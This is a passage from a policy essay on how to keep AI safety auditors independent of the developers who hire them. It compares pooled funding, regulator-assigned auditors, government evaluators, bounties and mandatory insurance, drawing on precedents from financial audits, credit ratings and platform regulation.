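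Bak-Coleman's hardest objection is that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence an evaluator. A law can do a little more. Illinois requires developers to give the auditor access to whatever it reasonably needs. The FRONTIER Act would do the same, and would also require an IVO to report any important limits on what it saw. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. These rules make it harder for a company to punish an auditor during an audit, but the company can still hire a different one next time.

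They also want standard contracts. Each developer now negotiates its own terms in private, so it can choose whichever evaluator accepts the narrowest questions or the weakest right to publish. Standard terms would give developers less scope to choose evaluators this way.

Developers could still shop for a favourable audit. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois law requires a real one. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to find and fix its faults, but the company could also use trial audits to find the most lenient auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that regulators and people suing developers could use an audit report as evidence, which gives developers another reason to care what the report says. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they commission, including trial ones,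 would make such shopping much easier to see.

### Audits of online platforms and hiring software

The Digital Services Act is the closest working example of these rules. The largest platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok, pay a firm to check every year whether they meet their legal duties, including the duty to reduce risks from their algorithms. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform whose overall result is not positive has a month to say how it will respond.

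In the first reports, which platforms published in late 2024, auditors reached negative conclusions about some duties at several companies, so a firm can evidently criticise the platform that pays it. But the number of negative conclusions doesn't show whether auditors were strict enough, because nobody knows how many the platforms deserved. Auditors in Gujarat also reported some violations, and only the back-checks revealed how many they had left out.

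In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned before the first reports came out that traditional audit firms might weaken the law. They expected standard procedures, tight deadlines and chains of subcontractors to displace more ambitious methods. They also describe a provision that could serve as a check on the auditors. It lets independent researchers, whom the platform doesn't choose or pay, apply to regulators for access to the platform's data. If the researchers' findings regularly contradicted the audits, that would be some evidence of leniency.

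Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The employer or the tool's vendor can pay the auditor, but the auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool and must have no job or financial stake at either company. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but the law sets no pass mark. If the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.75.

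This leaves the auditor little room to be lenient, but an employer that dislikes its result can avoid bad publicity more easily by deciding that its tool is exempt. The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the hiring decision, and employers judge this for themselves. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or didn't have to follow it.

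The city did little to check whether companies were complying with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency that enforces it had reviewed 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

AI developers would find it harder to avoid an audit by claiming to be exempt. Illinois decides which developers need one mainly by revenue and the computing power used to train a model, which are harder to dispute than how much a tool matters in a hiring decision. But auditors have far more discretion in assessing catastrophic risk than in calculating a ratio, so leniency is more likely to come from the auditor.

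### Licensing and inspecting auditors

A licence keeps out auditors with no relevant skills, and the rest could lose theirs. Fathom, the non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, praises the FRONTIER Act because the government could revoke an IVO's licence when its work fails in practice. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, but it did not keep auditors honest. Few auditors will fear losing a licence unless somebody checks their work.

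The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a good reason to report faults. It could also lead them to protect themselves by recommending dozens of precautions in every report, until developers and officials could no longer tell which ones mattered.

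Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB that would set standards for AI auditors, certify them, review their audits and withdraw certification from auditors who do poor work. The government would have the final say on the body's standards. A public website would show each company's auditor and latest results. They also want lead auditors to sign their findings, because research on financial audits suggests that signatures improve the work. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law both require this.

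PCAOB inspections expose weak audits but have not prevented them all. In 2023, two decades after Sarbanes-Oxley, inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed. Inspectors often pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and the accounts were not necessarily wrong. Still, many of these company-paid auditors did too little work even though they already had to rotate partners, faced limits on consulting and knew they might be inspected.

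Inspection seems to make auditors stricter. Some countries used to stop the PCAOB from inspecting local firms that audited companies listed in America. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these firms with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Those it could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls more often. Countries that blocked inspections may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the evidence on back-checks in Gujarat.

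This again raises Weil's objection that a government with enough experts to supervise AI auditors would have little need for those auditors. He adds that the inspector would have to withstand pressure from very powerful companies.

Officials can enforce many of the rules in this section without such experts. A lawyer or accountant can check whether a fee was contingent, whether the auditor also sold consulting, or whether someone on the team was talking to the company about a job. The objection applies to the harder question of whether the audit's conclusion was reasonable. Under the FRONTIER Act, that would mean judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which experts could dispute indefinitely.

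To answer that question, inspectors would need experts, though fewer than the auditors do. Suppose there are ten audits a year, and each takes 20 experts three months. The auditors would need the equivalent of 50 full-time experts, and inspectors who repeated a fifth of the work would need ten. In practice the government would have to hire more than ten, because it would need people who understand biological weapons, cyberattacks, deceptive models and corporate governance, even if some of them didn't have enough work to fill their time.

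The FRONTIER Act would let officials call on panels of outside experts for advice on particular risks, which would help. But many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies or the auditors, or hope to, so the panels would need conflict-of-interest rules of their own. Britain's AISI shows that a government can build a team of the necessary size, so Weil's objection is strongest against a government that passes a licensing law without paying for the inspectors.

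## Ways to take the choice of auditor or the payment away from the company

A company that both chooses and pays its auditor can reward a favourable report by rehiring the auditor or paying it more. A reform can remove either power without removing the other. In the previous section's example, a favourable report added $500,000 to an auditor's expected profit because it made the company more likely to rehire the auditor. That gain would disappear if a regulator drew the next auditor by lot, even if the company still paid the bill, but it would remain if a charity paid and the company still chose the auditor.

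| | The company pays | Someone else pays |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses | Audits under the Illinois law; Accenture's work for Anthropic | METR's donor-funded assessments |
| Someone else chooses | The bond-rating board proposed in 2010; some reviews ordered by Britain's financial regulator | Pooled funding; audits commissioned by users; government evaluators |

Pooled funding counts as payment by someone else because no company decides what its own auditor receives. Mandatory insurance is hard to place in the table because the developer chooses and pays an insurer, which chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues considered several of these designs but recommended none, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

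### Pooled funding

The plan that Tech Policy Press published in 2025 would have each leading developer pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. The top companies' capital spending at the time ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualified as an auditor, and choose and pay the auditors. It would rotate them so that none worked with the same developer for too long.

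If five developers paid $30 million each, the fund could buy 15 strict audits at the $10 million price used in the earlier example. But under a levy on capital spending, a developer that rents its computers would pay less than one that builds its own data centres, unless the levy also counted rent.

The plan relies on developers to join voluntarily, and their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, would bring the first members together. Anthropic might join, since it says it would prefer pooled or government funding to paying its own evaluator. But a company that supplied a fifth of the money could threaten to leave if it disliked the audits. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Board and can't take it back, but the Board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

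Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make payment compulsory and collect it in advance. They cite American drug companies, which have had to pay fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. In their design, auditors bid for each job by submitting a plan of the tests they would run. The fund's administrator rejects bidders that lack the necessary expertise or security, and only then compares prices. The developer can object to an auditor that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose the replacement.

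The administrator pays in stages, for example when the auditor finishes collecting data and when it delivers its report. The administrator doesn't see the findings, so it can't reward favourable ones. The fund also keeps a reserve for repeating audits, and neither the developers nor the original auditors can veto its use.

Auditors would want to please the administrator instead of the developer. That should improve their work if the administrator gives more jobs to auditors whose past work stood up to review, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. But the fund might be the only large buyer of AI audits, so an auditor it wrongly rejected could go out of business. A developer that won influence over the fund would gain influence over every auditor. To guard against this, Kalkar and colleagues would have a committee assign auditors, with members who serve fixed terms and step aside when they have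 a conflict of interest. Companies could still lobby legislators to cut the levy.

### Setting the fee

Once the company no longer negotiates the fee, someone else has to set it, and they may set it too low to cover a strict audit. In the worked example, a strict audit costs the auditor $10 million and a lenient one costs $1 million. At a fixed fee of $8 million, a strict auditor would lose $2 million and a lenient one would make $7 million, so only auditors who planned to skimp would want the work. The market fee in Gujarat had the same effect.

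At a fee of $15 million, a strict auditor would make $5 million and a lenient one $14 million. Skimping saves $9 million whatever the fee, so a higher fee doesn't make auditors strict unless they also risk losing something by skimping.

A generous fee gives auditors something to lose, as a prestige premium does. In the earlier example, a fee of $15 million made the auditor's future profits worth $45 million, so a 20 per cent chance of being exposed and losing those profits would just offset what it saves by skimping. At a fee of $11 million, exposure would have to be certain to offset that saving.

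However, higher fees mean fewer audits. A $150 million fund could buy 15 audits at $10 million each but only 10 at $15 million. A well-paid auditor will also try hard not to upset whoever can take the job away. If that person is a minister who wants a national AI company to succeed, the fee could give the auditor a reason to be lenient.

A single fee would also suit some audits badly. If one model costs $6 million to audit and another costs $20 million, a fee of $13 million wastes money on the first and doesn't cover a thorough audit of the second. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting companies' contributions in bands, based on the complexity of the work and the access it requires, and pricing each audit through competing bids. With bids, a regulator doesn't have to guess what each audit costs, but an auditor can win with a low bid and then cut corners. Paying by the hour would remove that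 temptation, but the auditor could then add unnecessary hours.

### Assigning auditors, and the bond-rating board

A regulator can choose the auditor and make the company pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside expert to review a financial firm. It may appoint the expert itself or let the firm appoint one, and the firm pays either way.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the American senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a new board under the Securities and Exchange Commission that would have assigned a credit rating agency to each security, instead of letting the issuer choose (Dyess, 2015, *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*). Issuers would still have paid for the ratings. Investors would have held most of the board's seats, with at least one seat each for issuers, rating agencies and an independent member.

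The Senate passed the proposal by 64 votes to 35 in 2010, but it never took effect. Representative Barney Frank removed it during negotiations between the two houses, saying there were too many questions about its consequences. Dyess also blames opposition from the rating industry. According to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, Congress instead told the SEC to study the idea, and to introduce it unless it found that a different system would serve the public better. Fortune (2010) quoted a critic who thought the study was meant mainly to spare legislators' feelings.

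The SEC's December 2012 report compared the board with two alternatives and recommended a public discussion, according to the law firm Orrick. The discussion took place in May 2013, but two years later Dyess was still describing the board as "hypothetical". In 2022, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee drafted the *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act*, which would have revived the idea and extended it to ordinary corporate borrowers.

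Some of the objections were weak. An industry group complained that the board would replace the agencies' independent judgment, but the board would only have chosen the agency, which would still have decided the rating itself. CEPR (2013), a Washington think tank separate from the European network with the same initials, replied that the government already decided which agencies were fit to rate securities.

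*NRSRO Nullification* (Parsont, 2012) raised a harder problem, which is that the board was also meant to give more work to the agencies that performed best, but the market had no agreed definition of an accurate rating. Parsont recommended that the board publish assessments of the agencies but not assign their work. The problem would be much worse for AI audits, because a bond eventually defaults or is repaid, whereas a dangerous model may never cause a disaster.

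A regulator that draws auditors by lot needs only a list of qualified auditors, without having to measure which is best. But a lottery gives the worst auditor on the list as much work as the best. Regulators could start with a lottery, then favour better auditors once repeated audits had shown who was reliable.

The board would have assigned only the first rating of each security. An issuer that disliked that rating could have bought a second from an agency of its choice. An AI developer could likewise buy a second audit and publicise the more flattering one, unless the law required it to give the assigned audit equal prominence.

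One of the SEC's alternatives was to rely more on an existing rule that gave other credit rating agencies access to the information an issuer had shared with the agency it hired, so that they could publish unsolicited ratings. Parsont reported that no agency had yet used this access. Letting rival auditors see a developer's evidence might also achieve little if nobody paid them to review it.

Another suggestion was to forbid an agency from rating two deals in a row for the same issuer. Dyess points out that the agency would still try to please the issuer in the hope of winning the deal after next.

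For risks that only two evaluators can assess, a lottery would at least stop the developer from always picking the more lenient one. But the developer could lobby over who was on the list. Stein and colleagues warn in the published version of their study that public tendering is inflexible, which matters when leading developers release models every few months. A regulator could avoid some of the delay by assigning auditors for a year at a time, before it knew which models they would test.

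### Payment by users of the report

Hospitals, banks or investors could commission audits of the AI systems they depend on. They would choose the auditor, negotiate its fee, and make the developer's cooperation a condition of buying the system. An auditor hoping for more work would then want to be useful to them.

Each user would prefer to let someone else pay for the audit and then read the results. Suppose an audit costs $10 million and would save each of 1,000 hospitals $50,000. Together they would save $50 million, but no single hospital would spend $10 million to save $50,000. The hospitals could solve this by paying $10,000 each through an association. Alternatively, the auditor could show the report only to subscribers, which would protect its income but keep the report from members of the public whom the system might harm.

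Credit rating agencies used to charge the investors who relied on their ratings, but they switched to charging the companies they rated. Dyess dates the switch to 1970, when the railway company Penn Central defaulted on $82 million of short-term debt. Investors stopped assuming that famous companies were safe and withheld their money, so companies began to seek ratings to reassure them. The agencies realised they could charge the companies for this. If customers insisted on AI audits, developers might likewise become the most eager buyers, which would give auditors a good reason to charge them instead.

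Car insurers have a stronger reason to pay for accurate information, because they pay for crashes. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, so pedestrians benefit without buying anything. A hospital that buys an AI model has no comparable reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

### Government evaluators

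A government can employ the evaluators itself, so that the company neither chooses nor pays them. The UK's AISI works this way and charges no fee that a developer could raise or withhold, but it still needs developers' agreement to test unreleased models.

Under the AI Act, experts on the EU's scientific panel can warn the EU's AI Office about a model that may pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must be independent of AI developers. The panel is an advisory group, so it relies on the AI Office for most of the staff and computing that a thorough evaluation needs.

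Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the most safety-critical tests themselves, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could do security audits, reviews of company practices and tests that need only the model's answers. They roughly estimate that a public body in the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff, as nuclear and medical regulators do.

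Governments would struggle to hire staff, because AI companies pay so much more. Kalkar and colleagues say it may be wise to place the body that supervises auditors outside the government, where public salary caps wouldn't apply. Stein and colleagues would add industry fees to the public budget. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, similarly takes money from both the American government and vehicle makers, and committees independent of these sponsors review its research.

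Public evaluators may also want to please politicians. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Governments are entitled to set priorities for bodies they fund, and the change doesn't show that ministers altered any finding. But a government can keep a subject out of an evaluator's reports by telling the evaluator not to study it. A government that is courting investment from an AI company, or using the company's models in its armed forces, might prefer not to hear that those models are dangerous.

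Interference would be harder if the evaluator's leaders had fixed terms, its budget were set several years ahead and it had a duty to publish its results. An evaluator could also share some tests with its counterparts in other countries, which would make it harder for any one government to hide an unwelcome result.

### Paying for accuracy

A fund that pays auditors can also have a second team repeat part of each audit and pay the first auditor more if the results agree. The Gujarat reform did this in its second year.

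Suppose an auditor reports that a model answered 10 per cent of 200 dangerous questions, and a back-check finds 20 per cent. The fund might deduct $100,000 for each percentage point of difference, which would cost the auditor $1 million. It should ignore small differences, though, because AI models often give different answers to the same question. If the true rate is 20 per cent, two honest tests of 200 answers will typically differ by about 4 points, which could cost an honest auditor $400,000.

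Paying auditors for agreeing with a second team works for results that the second team can reproduce. If the fund paid this way for judgments, such as whether a model might escape human control, an auditor would earn more by guessing the other team's opinion than by forming its own. Both teams might settle on whatever most experts already believed. The fund could instead pay for accuracy on the countable parts of an audit and pay a flat fee for the judgments.

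Paying auditors for accuracy also works poorly if companies still choose their auditors. Dyess discusses a proposal by the law professor Robert Rhee to take a small share of the three largest rating agencies' revenue and award it to the most accurate of them. Dyess objects that an agency could ignore the prize and attract issuers with generous ratings instead. If three auditors each contributed $1 million to a similar prize, the winner would receive $3 million, but an auditor that could make an extra $5 million by being lenient would earn more that way. If a fund assigned the work, leniency wouldn't bring in the extra $5 million, so a modest prize might be enough to encourage accuracy.

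### Why bounties for catching unsafe companies can fail

Bova and two co-authors warn that if governments pay auditors for each unsafe company they catch, this could stop a market for thorough AI audits from forming. In their model, each auditor first decides whether to be thorough or superficial. AI companies see each auditor's choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. Companies that neglect safety finish sooner and are more likely to win the market, but they risk a disaster.

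In the main example, a thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a superficial one never does. Thorough auditing loses 1 unit of money before any government payment, while superficial auditing breaks even. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but it can pay them in one of two ways:

- It can pay a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company that the auditor catches.
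- It can pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. Bova calls this a "vigilant" incentive.

The table gives the auditor's profit under each system.

| How companies behave | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: superficial | Returnable payment: thorough | Returnable payment: superficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
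| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, the superficial auditor does better in every row. A bounty of 2 would make thorough auditing profitable while companies were always unsafe, since −1 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.2. But companies would notice the thorough auditors and start behaving safely around them. The auditors would then have no unsafe companies to catch and would lose 1 again. Once they stopped auditing thoroughly, the companies could go back to being unsafe.

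The returnable payment rewards an auditor for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. In the last row, a thorough auditor keeps the 1.2 because the companies it audits are safe, and a superficial one has to give it back. The payment only needs to exceed the extra cost of being thorough. However, when companies are always safe, a superficial auditor earns more than a thorough one and doesn't have to give the payment back. Some auditors in the model therefore become complacent, and some companies then become unsafe again. Mixing the two systems can also do harm, because the market for thorough audits collapses if bounties make up 20 per cent of the payments.

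These results depend on companies knowing how thorough their auditor is before they decide how to behave. In a standard inspection game, neither side sees the other's choice first. With the same cost and detection rate, inspectors in that game would find it worth being thorough only if the share of unsafe companies was at least 1 ÷ (0.6 × bounty). That is 83 per cent for a bounty of 2 and 33 per cent for a bounty of 5, so a larger bounty makes more companies safe, but never all of them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes how harsher penalties for offenders in such games lead to fewer inspections and leave the rate of offending unchanged, because that rate depends only on the inspectors' rewards. A bounty might therefore work for surprise checks, but it is much less suited to audits that companies can anticipate.

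Bounties also give auditors a reason to exaggerate. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid paying auditors extra for finding more failures, as well as for favourable findings. Bova notes that an auditor whose reputation depended on catching companies would face the same incentives even without a formal bounty.

The returnable payment works only if the government can discover what the auditor missed, and for rare catastrophes that may mean waiting for one to happen. It also works less well in a version of the model with only ten AI companies, and frontier AI has fewer than that. The model also leaves out secret deals between companies and auditors. Bova thinks companies that set the price themselves would probably pay more to auditors they expected to be favourable, but might also pay more for prestige. The model tests neither suggestion.

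### Mandatory insurance

Weil would replace licensed verifiers with insurers. A law would require AI developers to carry at least a minimum amount of insurance against liability for the harm they cause. Before selling a policy, the insurer would assess the developer, using its own specialists or an independent auditor. It would set the premium, write safety conditions into the policy and keep checking on the developer while the policy ran. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights, would trigger a fresh assessment.

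An insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. Their expected losses are $10 million and $50 million a year. An insurer that mistook the careless developer for a careful one and charged it $12 million would lose an average of $38 million a year, whereas an auditor that made the same mistake would keep its fee. An insurer that was too strict and charged the careful developer $52 million would lose the client to a rival, so it would also have a reason not to exaggerate the risk.

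The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil argues that this would require no expertise in AI. When insurers have had no history of losses for new risks, such as satellites and nuclear reactors, they have charged more where they were unsure. A developer could therefore lower its premium by being easier to evaluate.

The developer would still choose its insurer and could look for an optimistic one. If five insurers made honest estimates of a $50 million expected loss, with a typical error of $10 million, the lowest estimate would average about $38 million. Choosing the most favourable of several honest audits has the same effect, but an insurer that underestimates the loss has to pay for its mistake and should learn to add a margin. It will learn quickly only if claims are frequent. Insurers also pay only for harm that courts blame on the developer,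 so they have little reason to worry about damage that victims could never trace to it.

*Insuring the Fallback* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that insurers would pay for good audits. It models insurance for firms that certify that people could still do a job if an AI system failed. When every firm in a category pays the same premium, competent firms pay extra to cover incompetent ones, and the insurer profits from the extra. A more precise audit would reduce that profit, so an insurer acting alone buys no audit, even though the insurer and its clients would jointly gain from one. Insurers could price each frontier developer separately because there are so few, which removes part of the problem. An insurer might still prefer to charge everyone more and save the cost of a good audit, unless a rival used better audits to offer careful developers a lower price.

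Weil accepts that insurance can't properly price the largest catastrophes. If a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. But an insurer with $20 billion would go bankrupt after paying that amount, so its expected loss is only $20 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. Weil compares such losses to those from COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

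For these risks, Weil adds several other measures:

- Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and public officials would oversee the risks that premiums don't reflect.
- Every frontier developer would pay a share of the damages if any one of them caused a catastrophe, much as American nuclear operators share the cost of an accident at any reactor. This would make more money available to victims and give developers a reason to care how careful their rivals are.
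- The government would cover part of the losses beyond what insurers could pay, as it does for terrorist attacks in the United States.
- Courts would award punitive damages for near misses. If a practice caused 100 near misses for every disaster costing $100 billion, damages of $1 billion for each near miss would make the developer pay for the risk while it still had the money.

Weil doubts that a government could hire the scarce experts it would need to supervise verifiers, and public oversight of catastrophic risks would need the same experts. Government cover would help victims, but it would not by itself make insurers stricter, because taxpayers would bear the loss.

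Making insurers liable for false assessments could also be difficult, judging by what happened to the credit-rating agencies. In 2010 Congress removed their protection from liability for negligent ratings in the official documents for new securities. According to Parsont, the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers put ratings in those documents, and the SEC then allowed issuers to leave them out. Insurers could similarly refuse to cover frontier developers. If the law still required coverage, the government would have to choose between stopping the developers and relaxing the rule.

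Weil also argues that many of the precautions that prevent ordinary claims, such as better protection against theft and closer monitoring of AI agents, would make catastrophes less likely too. The Hugging Face hack supports this, since it involved a kind of containment failure that could also cause much greater harm. But other precautions protect mainly against catastrophe. Holding back a profitable model because it might help someone make a biological weapon could cost a developer billions and prevent hardly any ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little reason to insist on it.
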